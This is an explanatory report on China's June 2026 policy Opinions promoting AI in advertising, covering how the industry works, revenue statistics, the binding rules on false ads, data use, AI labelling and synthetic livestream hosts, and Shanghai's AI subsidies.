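# China's June 2026 policy on artificial intelligence in advertising

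## How advertising works in China and where AI comes in

In June 2026, six Chinese government agencies led by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) published a policy document on developing the country's advertising industry (the Opinions). The agencies ask for wider use of artificial intelligence (AI) in advertising and stricter action against illegal advertisements made with AI. Xinhua's *六部门发文促进新时代广告产业高质量发展* (2026) reported the document on 8 June. The full text followed on 23 June, and China News Service's *事关广告产业高质量发展 六部门提出六大举措* (2026) took it from SAMR's website.

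### The parties to an advertisement

China's Advertising Law sorts the people behind an advertisement by what they do. The advertiser is the person or company that wants to promote its goods or services. An advertising operator, such as an agency or production studio, designs, produces or places advertisements for the advertiser. A publisher shows the advertisement to the public, and can be a television station, a newspaper, a website or someone with a social media account. An endorser is someone other than the advertiser, usually a celebrity or blogger, who recommends the product using their own name or image.

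An internet platform's duties under this scheme depend on what it does. A platform that merely provides the app on which others publish only has to stop illegal advertisements that it knows about or should know about. But a shopping platform that sells places in its search results is also a publisher, and if it designs advertisements for its merchants, it is an operator as well. SAMR's *关于《互联网广告管理暂行办法》的修订说明*, which explains why the agency rewrote its internet advertising rules, describes internet advertising as a long chain with many kinds of participants, in which cases are hard to investigate and a few large platforms dominate. SAMR concluded that platforms should carry more of the responsibility. Its April 2026 notice on internet advertising applies to platform operators as well as advertisers, advertising operators and publishers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Notice on deepening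 governance of Internet advertising ecosystem enters into force* (2026).

### The six agencies

SAMR enforces the Advertising Law, along with competition and product-quality law, and is also responsible for helping the advertising industry grow. Its national monitoring centre checked internet advertisements more than 200 million times in 2025 (Chen, 2026, *中国广告业务收入首破两万亿元大关，五年实现翻番*). The Opinions give SAMR the lead in carrying them out.

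The other five agencies each hold something that advertising depends on:

- The National Development and Reform Commission is the State Council's economic planner; it drafts the five-year plans and steers large public investments.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, personal information and algorithms. The Opinions list it under its Communist Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, but the two names belong to one body.
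- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology makes industrial policy and licenses telecoms and internet services.
- The National Radio and Television Administration supervises broadcasters and online video programmes, including the advertising they carry.
- The National Data Administration, founded in 2023, works on the rules and infrastructure for sharing and trading data.

### Laws, regulations, rules and opinions

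An official document's power over a company depends largely on who issued it. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws (法律), such as the Advertising Law. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations (行政法规), such as the Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025. These regulations must not contradict laws. Below them are departmental rules (部门规章), which ministries and agencies write, sometimes jointly. Departmental rules fill in the details of higher law, and the only penalties they can create on their own are warnings, public criticism and fines up to a limit set by the State Council. Most Chinese rules on AI-generated content are at this level.

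A policy opinion (意见) ranks lower still. It sets goals for government bodies, and under the Administrative Penalty Law a document of this rank cannot create a penalty. GALA's *New Chinese Policy Encourages AI in Advertising* (2026), a note from an international network of advertising lawyers, calls the Opinions a "non-binding policy opinion". Ignoring the Opinions is not itself illegal, but a company that does so may well break one of the laws they direct officials to enforce.

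A document's title is an unreliable guide to its legal force. "Measures" are usually departmental rules and bind companies fully, even when the title includes "interim". The 2016 Interim Measures on internet advertising stayed in force for almost seven years.

### One advertisement, step by step

Take a company that sells electric kettles and wants to advertise them on a short-video app.

An advertiser starts by making the advertisement. Until recently that meant a script, a shoot and an editor, so a small seller might have had two or three versions to try. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or video, can turn a product photograph and a few lines of description into dozens. The People's Government of Hunan Province's *AI Reshapes Marketing Ecosystem, Short Videos Become New Growth Engine* (2026) cites an industry report that puts the growth in creative output at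 more than tenfold, but gives no baseline for the figure. The platform screens each advertisement before it runs. Software does most of the screening too, and human reviewers handle the doubtful cases.

The seller can then target people by age, city or interest, or give the platform a list of past customers and have a model look for users who behave like them. Many advertisers now specify very little and leave the search to the platform.

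The seller then has to bid for advertising slots. The platform auctions each slot separately, in a fraction of a second, when a user opens the app or scrolls to the next video. Nobody could bid by hand at that speed, so the seller sets a budget and a target cost per order, say 40 yuan, and automated bidding software adjusts the bid from one auction to the next to make the budget last and keep the average cost per order near the target.

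Ranking decides who wins, and here the highest bid can lose. The platform has views to sell, but the advertiser in this example pays only for orders, so the platform needs to estimate how many orders a view will bring. It uses two predictions. The click-through rate is the share of views that lead to a click, and the conversion rate is the share of clicks that lead to a purchase. Multiplied together with the bid, they give the income that the platform can expect:

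value of 1,000 views = 1,000 × bid per order × click-through rate × conversion rate

Suppose that two sellers, A and B, compete for the same slot.

| | Bid per order | Click-through rate | Conversion rate | Value of 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 yuan | 2% | 5% | 40 yuan |
| B, old advertisement | 60 yuan | 1% | 5% | 30 yuan |
| B, AI-made advertisement | 60 yuan | 1.5% | 5% | 45 yuan |

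Most of the commercial case for generative AI in advertising is that a better advertisement can substitute for a higher bid. Suppose advertisers A and B compete for the same space, with A offering the platform 40 yuan per order and B offering 60. A thousand views of A's advertisement bring 20 clicks and one order, so they are worth 40 yuan to the platform. A thousand views of B's bring only 10 clicks and on average half an order, worth 30 yuan, so A wins. If B uses AI to make a better advertisement that raises its click-through rate to 1.5%, its thousand views are worth 45 yuan and it wins without raising its bid. With the old advertisement, B would have had to offer more than 80 yuan per order to win.

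The gain depends on the extra clicks leading to purchases. If the new advertisement attracts curious people who do not buy, and B's conversion rate drops from 5% to 4%, its value falls to 36 yuan and A wins again. The formula also does not measure whether an advertisement is truthful, so a faked before-and-after picture that increases both rates raises the advertisement's ranking just as an honest improvement would, until a reviewer or a regulator takes it down. Real platforms add other terms, such as a penalty for advertisements that users hide or report, and their pricing rules vary, but the core calculation is usually similar.

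The two rates are forecasts from a kind of AI that predates generative AI. Models trained on the past behaviour of very many users predict what a particular person will do with a particular advertisement.

The last step is measurement. The platform records who watched, clicked and bought, and when a buyer has seen several advertisements, it tries to work out which one led to the sale. Models help fill gaps in the records, for example when someone watches on one device and orders on another. The results go back into the prediction models and the bidding software, so measurement errors also affect later auctions.

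### How large the industry is

SAMR puts the advertising industry's 2025 revenue at 2.05 trillion yuan, up 32.6% from the 1.546 trillion that Liu reported for 2024 for China News Service. SAMR also ranks China's advertising market as the second largest in the world (Zuo, 2026, *市场监管总局：2025年中国广告业务收入首次突破两万亿元*).

English versions of these numbers can contain conversion errors because Chinese statistics use the unit 亿元, which is 100 million yuan. The official total is 20,502.1亿元, or about 2.05 trillion yuan. GMT8 Press' *In 2025, China's advertising industry revenue exceeded 2 trillion yuan* (2026) has the correct scale in its headline but gives the total as "20,502.1 billion yuan", which is ten times too high.

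Internet advertising brought in 1.357 trillion yuan in 2025, or 66.2% of all advertising revenue, according to Lin (2026), in *我国广告产业年收入破2万亿元*. Zuo gives 43.5% for 2020. A higher figure in circulation, 89.1%, is the internet's share of publishing revenue alone, which leaves out design, production and agency work. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Zhejiang account for 68.5% of all advertising revenue, partly because SAMR assigns revenue to the place where a company has its legal seat, and the largest platforms have theirs there.

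The industry's estimate of internet advertising is far lower, at 725.7 billion yuan for 2025, up 11.5%. The Interactive Marketing Lab in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, compiles it with a market research institute and Beijing Normal University. The gap of more than 600 billion yuan seems to have two main causes.

One is double counting. The 2025 figures follow SAMR's survey rules, *广告业统计调查制度* (2023), which define advertising revenue as the sum of design, production, agency, publishing and other income. Each legal entity reports its own revenue, even inside a corporate group. Suppose the kettle company pays an agency 100 yuan, and the agency keeps 10 and spends 90 on the video app. If the agency books the full 100 as revenue, the survey records 190 yuan of revenue for 100 yuan of spending. The rules have no step for removing the duplicate.

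That cannot be the whole explanation, since internet publishing alone came to 1.252 trillion yuan. The other cause is probably the definition of advertising. SAMR instructs platforms to include fees for promotion and for steering users to a merchant, even when they are invoiced as "information services". The lab's definition is narrower. Its *2021年中国互联网广告数据报告* (2022) counted 543.5 billion yuan of internet advertising for 2021 and, separately, 617.3 billion of internet "marketing". If the lab still divides the market this way, much of what SAMR includes falls outside the lab's 725.7 billion. In that case, the lab's figure better reflects what companies spend on online advertisements in the ordinary sense, while SAMR's better reflects the turnover of everyone who earns money from them. SAMR's *广告业统计调查制度* (2026), which renews the survey until July 2029, keeps the same definition of revenue,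 so the two series will probably continue to differ.

The growth of 32.6% is harder to accept. SAMR also surveys the top 5% of advertising businesses every quarter, and GMT8 Press' *In the first three quarters, the top advertising enterprises and institutions nationwide* (2025) put their revenue for January to September 2025 at 1.388 trillion yuan, up only 9.6%. Subtracting those nine months from both annual totals leaves the fourth quarter of the top businesses plus the whole year of all the others. That remainder would have to have grown from about 0.28 trillion yuan to 0.66 trillion, which is too much for a good shopping season to explain. Local offices add newly found companies to the survey each November, which may explain some of the increase. But those companies would also have added employees, and the industry's workforce stayed about the same size, according to Li (2026), in *《中国广告业发展指数报告(2026)》发布*,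 for the state broadcaster CCTV. Perhaps the large platforms classed more of their income as advertising in the annual return than in the quarterly ones. Either way, advertising itself very likely grew by less than a third in 2025. For the first quarter of 2026, SAMR reported growth of 17.1% among the top businesses, according to Zhao and Dai (2026), in *首破2万亿元 中国广告业最新“成绩单”出炉*.

### The development index

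On 23 June 2026, the day the full text of the Opinions appeared in the press, SAMR and the China Economic Information Service published their yearly index of the advertising industry's development. The index was 143.3 points for 2025, up 11.6% from 2024. The two bodies' *中国广告业发展指数报告* (2025) gives a figure of 119.0 for 2023 and describes the index as a reference for officials and a guide for businesses.

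Li reports the four scores that make up the index. Industry strength, which covers size, structure, vitality and innovation, reached 161.1 and rose fastest, by 17.2%. Economic benefit, at 138.8, covers profitability, tax payments and the industry's weight in the economy. Social benefit, at 139.8, includes employment, public-service advertising and the state of law enforcement. The industry's environment, at 133.4, reflects economic growth, government policy and the supply of skilled staff.

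The index combines many different things, including SAMR's own enforcement, so it rises when the agency enforces the law more effectively. The doubts about the revenue figures also apply to the index. Revenue per employee rose by 30.1% in 2025, and SAMR attributes the industry's growth to technology rather than hiring in its report. AI may have contributed, but revenue per employee would also rise if platforms counted more of their revenue as advertising, and none of the four scores measures the use of AI separately.

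## The binding rules on AI advertising, 2015 to early 2026

China has no single law on AI in advertising. Several bodies have written rules for different purposes, and an advertisement has to satisfy all of these rules. SAMR's rules deal mostly with what an advertisement claims, while the CAC's deal mostly with software-generated content and how software picks content for people.

### The Advertising Law

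The Advertising Law dates from 1994. The national legislature overhauled it in 2015 and amended it in 2018 and 2021, and the 2021 text is still valid, according to China Justice Observer's *Advertising Law of China (2021)*. The law is unlikely to change soon, because the Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026 does not include it among the 34 bills for debate or on the list of bills in preparation. AI appears on the second list only as a subject for research and drafting.

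The law binds advertisers, operators, publishers and endorsers whatever tools they use, so it covers AI-made advertisements without a special clause. The advertiser is responsible for the truth of the content. Article 28 defines a false advertisement as one that deceives or misleads consumers with false or misleading content (*Advertising Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2021)*, translated by Sabio). Its examples include advertising a product that does not exist and misstating a product's performance, ingredients, price or sales in a way that substantially affects the decision to buy. They also include citing forged or unverifiable research or statistics and claiming an effect that the product does not have. An AI-generated before-and-after picture for a skin cream would normally count as a claim of a false effect.

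Health claims have stricter limits. Health food (保健食品) is a regulated category of products, mostly supplements, with an officially recognised health function. Under Article 18, its advertisements may not guarantee efficacy or safety, refer to preventing or treating disease, suggest that people need the product to stay healthy, compare it with medicines or use endorsers. They must also state prominently that the product cannot replace medicine. Advertisements for ordinary food can claim even less, because Article 17 bans disease-treatment claims for everything except medical treatment, medicines and medical devices, as well as wording that could make a product look like one of these.

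Advertisements for medical treatment, medicines, medical devices, health food and a few other products need official approval before they run. SAMR's specification for these reviews assigns health food advertisements to provincial market regulators, who follow interim measures from 2020. The Opinions call for revising those measures.

The law ties most fines to the advertising fees, with fixed amounts for cases where nobody can calculate the fees or they are "significantly low". The two scales that matter most for AI-made advertisements are these:

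| Breach | Usual fine | If fees are unknown or very low | Serious cases | Serious cases, fees unknown or very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False advertisement (Article 55) | 3 to 5 times the fees | 200,000 to 1 million yuan | 5 to 10 times the fees | 1 to 2 million yuan |
| Banned health claim, or no prior review (Article 58) | 1 to 3 times the fees | 100,000 to 200,000 yuan | 3 to 5 times the fees | 200,000 to 1 million yuan |

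For false advertisements, three or more offences within two years count as serious. The company can also lose its business licence in serious cases under either article. Operators and publishers face the same penalty scales, and forfeit their fees, but only if they knew or should have known about the breach.

### Targeting people with their own data

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, binds whoever decides how to use personal data, which can be the platform or a seller that uploads a list of past customers. Companies that market to people through automated decisions must offer an option that does not rely on personal characteristics, or a way to refuse (Xinhua, 2021). Sensitive data, including medical information and biometrics, require the person's individual consent, so a platform would need that consent before using medical records to find buyers for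 a health food.

The right to refuse covers only the use of personal characteristics. People who exercise it may see as many advertisements as before, though less closely matched to them.

The *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021) sets potentially the largest fines in this body of rules. Article 66 allows fines of up to 1 million yuan when a company refuses to correct a breach, and up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in grave cases.

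The CAC, SAMR and two ministries issued provisions on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. The provisions cover software that personalises, ranks or generates content, which includes most of the software used in an advertising auction. Platforms must tell users that an algorithm is selecting content for them and publish the basic principles on which it works. They must put the right to refuse into practice by letting users turn the algorithm off with immediate effect. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags the platform has given them. Platforms may not design models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, or use what they know of customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

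Article 9 contains an early form of the labelling duty. A platform that finds synthetic content without a conspicuous label must add one before the content can spread further. Where no higher law sets a penalty, a platform that breaks this rule or lacks the off switch gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the fine is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the regulator can temporarily stop it from posting new content, which is a greater threat to a large platform than the fine.

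### Synthetic faces and voices

The CAC and the ministries for industry and for public security issued the deep synthesis provisions, which took effect on 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis is an older term for much of what people now call generative AI. The definition covers software that generates or edits text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes, including tools that swap faces or clone voices.

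The provisions bind the companies that offer such tools, the companies that supply the technology, and the users, including advertisers who make videos with someone else's tool. The provider must check users' identities and review their inputs and the tool's output. It must also add a technical mark to the output, plus a conspicuous label where the public could mistake the content for something real. The services covered by the labeling rule include face generation, voice imitation and software that writes like a person. Nobody may use technical means to remove or hide the marks.

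If a tool can edit faces or voices, its provider must prompt the user to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and get their separate consent. The Advertising Law also requires the advertiser or operator to have written consent before using anyone's name or image. A seller who wants to reuse an actor's face in new videos therefore needs permission for the editing as well as the advertising, though one well-drafted contract could presumably cover both.

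The provisions set no fines. Article 22 refers regulators to other laws and tells them to punish more heavily when the consequences are serious.

### The 2023 Measures on internet advertising

SAMR's Measures on internet advertising apply the Advertising Law to websites, apps and livestreams. They took effect on 1 May 2023, two months after SAMR issued them. Anyone who publishes advertisements by algorithmic recommendation must keep the algorithm's rules and the placement records on file with the advertisement, generally for at least three years after it stops running. Two users rarely see the same personalised advertisements, so without these records an investigator would have trouble finding out who saw one. Failing to keep them can bring a fine of up to 50,000 yuan.

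Article 7 restricts the use of AI more, although it does not mention the technology. An advertisement that needs prior review must run as approved, without cuts, splices or changes, and any altered version needs a new approval. If a company uses AI to generate dozens of versions of an advertisement for a medicine or health food, each one must go through review before it runs. A seller who skips this step faces the Article 58 fine even if every version is accurate.

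The Measures also forbid health advertisements disguised as lessons on healthy living. A video about diet may not show a shopping link for a related health food on the same page. For most other products, tutorials and reviews may include a shopping link, but the publisher must conspicuously mark them as advertisements.

Platforms must monitor the advertisements that others post, keep records of who posted them, remove illegal ones and cooperate with investigators. A platform that knows or should know about an illegal advertisement and fails to stop it loses its illegal gains. It also pays a fine of one to three times those gains if they reach 50,000 yuan, or 10,000 to 50,000 yuan if they do not.

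A platform that is the publisher must also check the advertisement and its supporting documents before publication. Under SAMR's August 2024 guide on identifying internet advertisements, the user who posts an advertisement is normally its publisher, but a platform also counts as a publisher if its staff or algorithms interfere with the natural ranking in a way that amounts to advertising. A platform will therefore often be a publisher when a seller pays it to push a video to more people.

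### Services that generate content for the public

The interim measures on generative AI from the CAC and six other agencies took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China, but not to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. An advertising agency that uses a model only in its own studio is therefore probably not covered, though its advertisements are still subject to all the other rules. A platform that lets any merchant on its site generate videos probably is covered.

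Providers are responsible as content producers for what their services generate. They must label synthetic images and video as the deep synthesis provisions require, and act when they find users breaking the law. Penalties again come mostly from other laws. Where those laws contain no applicable penalty, regulators can issue warnings and order corrections. In serious cases they can suspend the service, but they cannot impose a fine under these measures alone.

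### The duty to label AI-generated content

By 2025 three sets of rules required labels for AI-generated content, but none specified in detail what a label should look like. The labelling measures, which the CAC and three other agencies issued on 7 March 2025 and which took effect on 1 September, supply that detail. In its official answers to reporters, the CAC describes them as a normative document, which ranks below the departmental rules they build on. A mandatory national standard also took effect on 1 September. It is marked "GB", whereas recommended standards are marked "GB/T". Mandatory standards have an authority close to that of law, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

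The two kinds of label are explicit labels, which are notices people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are machine-readable marks in the file's data.

The standard, GB 45438-2025, requires an explicit label on an image or video to contain either "人工智能" (artificial intelligence) or "AI", with a word for "generated" or "synthesised", so "AI生成" ("AI-generated") is enough. The text must be legible, sit at an edge or corner, and have a height of at least 5% of the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels on a vertical video 1,080 pixels wide. In a video, the label must appear in the opening frames and stay for at least two seconds at normal speed. The labelling measures also require a notice near the player. For audio, the provider can add a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is "AI" in Morse code.

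The implicit label is a field in the file's metadata with "AIGC" in its name. It records whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated, along with the producer, the distributing platform and the number each used. The agencies encourage digital watermarks inside the picture or sound but do not require them, because of the cost and technical difficulty. Metadata can disappear when someone records a screen or converts a file, which leaves the platform with less information for identifying AI-generated content.

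Companies that offer the generation tools must add implicit labels to the files, and explicit labels where the content could confuse or mislead the public. Files that users download or export must still contain the explicit label. The one exception is that a provider may, on request, supply content without an explicit label if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps a record of who received the content for at least six months. This lets an advertising studio edit footage that has no explicit label, but the studio must declare and label the result before it reaches the public.

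Platforms that distribute content must check its metadata. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers so. If it doesn't, but the user declares the content AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers that it may be. If there is neither a metadata mark nor a declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of generation, it must tell viewers that it suspects the content is AI-generated. In all three cases, the platform must also write its own name and a content number into the file. Platforms must also give users a labelling tool and remind them to use it.

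Users, including advertisers, who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's label. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels, or supply tools for doing so. App stores must ask whether an app generates content with AI and check its labelling documents.

OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* points out that this framework names a liable party at every layer, from model developers to end users, and asks whether it works as well in practice as on paper. One reason for doubt is that the labelling measures set no fines of their own and, like the deep synthesis provisions, leave penalties to other laws. A platform that finds unlabelled content and lets it spread can be fined under the algorithm provisions. It is much less clear which fine applies to a seller who merely forgets to label a truthful video, and the most likely consequence is that the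 platform adds a label or removes the video.

### AI hosts in livestreams

SAMR and the CAC published measures on livestream e-commerce in January 2026, which set a clearer penalty for livestream shopping and took effect on 1 February. *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector* (Zhang, 2026) describes them as the first rules for this industry to cover AI-generated hosts.

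A seller or studio that runs a livestream with an AI-generated figure must label the figure and keep reminding viewers that AI made it. This is stricter than the rule for recorded video, where a two-second label at the start can be enough, which makes sense because people join a livestream at any point. The person or company running the livestream is liable for what the figure does wrong. If they fail to label it, SAMR's local offices first order a correction, then impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if they refuse or the case is serious.

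It is also illegal to run a livestream that uses AI to fabricate commercial information or to impersonate someone in order to sell. The platform must take effective steps against this or risk a fine of the same size.

Only some livestream content is legally advertising. The measures generally count it as such when an influential person recommends someone else's product, or when somebody posts an edited recording of the livestream to promote the product. The Advertising Law's duties then also apply. According to a guide for retailers by the lawyer Huang Chunlin, the CAC published draft measures on "digital humans" for comment on 3 April 2026, so more rules on AI figures may follow.

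### A synthetic doctor sells a health food

Suppose a company sells a registered health food in capsules. It generates a video in which a grey-haired doctor in a white coat tells viewers that the capsules lower blood pressure. The doctor does not exist and the capsules have no such effect. The company posts the video with a correct AI label and a shopping link, without submitting it for review, and pays the platform to promote it.

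The claim breaks Article 28 of the Advertising Law because it is false (the product does not have the effect), and Article 18 because it refers to treating a disease, which is banned in advertisements for health food. Publishing the advertisement without review is another breach. If the company presents the video as a health lesson, the shopping link also violates the 2023 Measures.

Article 18 bans endorsers, but the law defines an endorser as a person or organisation, and the synthetic doctor is neither. This helps the company little, because the 2020 interim review measures separately forbid using a doctor's name or image to recommend a health food, and an invented medical authority is misleading in any case. If the figure has the face of a real doctor who never agreed to it, that doctor can also sue.

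The company is liable first, as the advertiser. If it hired a studio, the studio is liable if it knew or should have known that the advertisement was false. A studio that generated the doctor would know the doctor was not real, but it might still have believed the claim about blood pressure. The platform accepted money to promote the video, so it is probably a publisher and had to check for an approval document. For health products, Shanghai's guidance of November 2025 requires operators and publishers to look at the approval and compare the advertisement with the approved sample. The provider of the video model must follow the CAC's rules for reviewing and marking the output, but the Advertising Law would apply to it only if it also designed, made or published the advertisement for the company.

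If the company paid 60,000 yuan in advertising fees, the banned health claim and the missing review would each carry a fine of one to three times that amount, or 60,000 to 180,000 yuan. The false advertisement would carry a fine of three to five times the fees, or 180,000 to 300,000 yuan. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, regulators may not fine the same act twice, and when one act breaks several provisions, they apply the one with the highest fine. If they treat the video as a single act, the fine would therefore be 180,000 to 300,000 yuan. In a serious case, it would be 300,000 to 600,000 yuan.

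If the company instead makes the video itself for a few yuan and posts it on its own account without paid promotion, the fees are so low that the fixed amounts apply. The fine for a false advertisement then starts at 200,000 yuan, which is more than the minimum for the company that spent 60,000. Many more cases will fall into these fixed bands because generative AI removes most of the cost of making an advertisement. In October 2025, SAMR published two cases in which companies had used AI-made figures in advertisements and paid fines of 200,000 and 1.2 million yuan, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025).

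Buyers who suffer harm can also claim compensation. Because the product concerns people's health, the studio is jointly liable with the company, as is the platform if it is the publisher. They are liable for compensation even if they did not know that the advertisement was false, although not knowing can protect them from a fine.

The AI label changes none of this. Article 28 applies to content that misleads viewers about the product, and viewers who know from the label that the doctor is synthetic can still believe that the capsules lower blood pressure. Even if the claim were true, the ad would break Article 18, which bans references to treating disease in health-food advertising. A company with good evidence that its product treats high blood pressure would have to get it approved as a medicine before advertising it that way. Without the label, the ad would also break the labelling rules.

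### The same product, advertised truthfully

Suppose the company starts again and replaces the doctor with an ordinary synthetic presenter, who describes the ingredients and states the product's health function exactly as registered. The presenter does not promise results, mention any disease or pretend to have taken the capsules. The video displays the notice that the product cannot replace medicine, and the AI label is in the corner of the opening frames. The provincial regulator approves this version, and the company runs it unchanged, declares it as AI-generated and marks it as an advertisement.

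This video is lawful, because the rules don't forbid a synthetic presenter as such, even for health food. But the company can still break the rules even if the advertisement is truthful. If it asks the model for a shorter cut with a different opening, the new version needs its own approval. Running it without approval carries a fine of one to three times the advertising fees, or 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the fees are very low. The label belongs in the version submitted for review, because adding it to the picture later could count as a change. If the presenter's face belongs to a real actor, the company needs that actor's consent. If the platform shows the video only to people whose medical data suggest high blood pressure, it needs their consent too.

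A company that finds this too slow has a simpler option in at least one city. Under Shenzhen's non-binding guidance on health-product advertisements, an objective description of a product does not count as an advertisement if it sticks to facts such as the name, price, ingredients, approved function and directions for use. A synthetic presenter that only read out the packaging might therefore not count as advertising, but one that urged viewers to buy would.

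## State support for AI advertising before the Opinions, 2022 to June 2026

Before the Opinions called for more AI in advertising, SAMR had already encouraged it in a plan for 2021 to 2025. By the end of 2025, some local governments were also offering to pay part of companies' AI costs.

### The advertising plan for 2021 to 2025

SAMR published its five-year plan for the advertising industry in 2022, a year into the period it covered. In the plan, SAMR encouraged wide use of AI, which it listed alongside the internet, blockchain, big data and cloud computing. The plan did not mention generative AI. At the time, AI in advertising mostly meant the prediction models used for targeting and auctions.

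The plan provided little new money. It pointed advertising companies to general schemes, such as the extra tax deduction for research spending and "high-tech enterprise" status. It set no targets for revenue or AI use. Its few numerical goals concerned smaller matters, such as training 100,000 people and creating 10 to 20 national research bases for public-service advertising.

SAMR also wanted regulators to use AI to find illegal advertisements and reduce manual review. It listed the protection of user data among the problems new technology was causing. So the mix of promotion and control in the Opinions goes back at least to this plan.

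The other main instrument was the advertising park, a site where agencies, studios and technology companies share premises and services. China had 29 national parks by the end of 2020, plus provincial and local ones. SAMR asked the national parks to specialise in their region's existing strengths, and those in the east to work with those in the centre and west. Shared services were meant to lower tenants' costs. Local governments then wrote their own plans. A draft from Beijing's Chaoyang district, *北京市朝阳区数字广告产业发展三年行动计划（2025-2027年）*, cites the national plan and proposes a cluster of digital advertising companies that use AI, among other technologies.

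### Drafting the Opinions

The fifth of 24 tasks in SAMR's 2025 work plan for the country's advertising regulators is to study and issue a document with the same title as the Opinions. The task also includes a guide to existing support for advertising companies, which SAMR completed in March 2025 and which covers 35 measures on matters such as taxes, loans and hiring. The guide cites the work plan, so SAMR had decided by March 2025 to write the Opinions, about 15 months before they appeared. Because the task was in an annual plan, the Opinions probably came out later than SAMR intended.

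None of the 24 tasks mentions AI. The closest task is to support trial parks for digital advertising. The drafters may have made AI prominent in the Opinions later, perhaps after the State Council made it a national priority in August 2025. But SAMR had already promoted AI in the 2022 plan, so they may have meant to include it from the start.

SAMR was also preparing its five-year advertising plan for 2026 to 2030, a separate document from the Opinions. From 28 May to 30 June 2025, it asked the public for suggestions on the plan's goals, major projects and policies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation closes consultation* (2025).

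### AI Plus

The national priority of August 2025 was AI Plus, the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) are addressed to every provincial government and every ministry. They name six fields for wider use of AI, including consumption. The State Council wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Neither target is specific to advertising. The programme gave advertising officials a national policy to cite when they asked for money, and Shanghai's officials cited it within weeks.

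The measures on "AI plus consumption" came too late to influence the Opinions much. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) dated them 9 June and published them on 18 June, between the first news of the Opinions and the release of their full text. Xinhua's *China Unveils Measures to Boost "AI Plus Consumption"* (2026) reports 17 measures in five areas. Many concern products such as AI glasses, smart appliances and companion robots. AI-driven e-commerce is also a priority, according to *MOFCOM and Seven Other Ministries Release Implementation Opinions*, a summary by the American technology trade association USITO. Three of the eight agencies that issued the measures also signed the Opinions, but SAMR is not among the eight. The measures will probably affect advertising mainly indirectly, by creating new products to promote and increasing shopping through AI services.

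### Shanghai's twelve measures

Shanghai has the most detailed local scheme. On 5 September 2025, the city's Administration for Market Regulation issued twelve measures on AI in advertising. It made them public four days later at the opening of the city's advertising festival (Qian, 2025, *Shanghai unveils new measures to boost AI-powered advertising*).

The grants most likely to interest an ordinary advertising company cover private deployment, training material and rented compute. For private deployment, which means running another company's model on servers the advertising company controls, the Shanghai regulator offers up to 50% of the contract, capped at 5 million yuan. It also offers up to 30% of the cost of training material bought from an unrelated company, with the same cap. For rented compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run models, the regulator only encourages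 districts "with the means" to pay up to 30%, and no more than 20 million yuan a year to any one company.

Larger sums are available for more ambitious work. A company that develops its own advertising agent can receive up to 12 million yuan from the city and district together, if the agent is already in use and has found a market. Sales of a new AI software product to its first customers can qualify for a grant of up to 30% of the contract, capped at 20 million yuan. A project that the city selects as a model for others can get up to 20% of its investment, capped at 10 million yuan. The regulator also supports AI tools that check advertisements for legal problems before they run, and is developing an agent to use in its own monitoring.

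Much of this support was already available. In July 2025, Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission had announced the same rates and caps for model deployment and training material, for companies in any industry. It set aside 300 million yuan in vouchers for models, 100 million for training material and 600 million for compute. The provision that districts might pay 10% to 50% of research spending, up to 5 million yuan, matches a promise Chongming district made to its advertising companies in December 2024. The twelve measures mostly gathered existing offers into one document for the advertising industry, which may still have helped companies that did not know they qualified.

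### What one company could receive

For example, an advertising company in Shanghai might spend 6 million yuan in a year to deploy an AI model on its own servers, 2 million on training text and 10 million on renting compute. At the highest rates in the twelve measures, it would get back 6.6 million of the 18 million yuan, or 37%.

| Cost | Highest rate | Cap | Who pays | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
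| Model deployment, 6 million yuan | 50% | 5 million yuan | City | 3 million yuan |
| Training text, 2 million yuan | 30% | 5 million yuan | City | 0.6 million yuan |
| Rented compute, 10 million yuan | 30% | 20 million yuan a year | District, if it chooses to | 3 million yuan |
| Total, 18 million yuan | | | | 6.6 million yuan |

At this size, the company would not reach any of the caps. It would need a contract of 10 million yuan to reach the cap on model deployment, and about 67 million yuan of rent to reach the cap on compute.

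The district matters much more, because the total falls to 3.6 million yuan if it does not offer the compute grant. The company could then apply to the city's general AI scheme, which pays the same 30% for compute from municipal funds. In April 2026 the economy and informatisation commission invited applications for all three kinds of voucher and named advertising among the eligible industries. The first application period ran from 8 to 27 May.

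It is less clear whether a company can collect all three vouchers from the city for the same project. The invitation excludes projects that have received other municipal funding, but the declaration that applicants sign excludes only costs that have received it. If officials apply the rule to costs, the company can claim for the model, the text and the compute, since these are separate costs. If they apply it to projects and count each voucher as other funding, the company can claim only one, worth at most 3 million yuan. The first reading seems more likely, because the invitation presents the vouchers as three parts of one programme and has a separate audit form for each. A compute grant from the district would not affect eligibility under either reading, because it is not municipal money.

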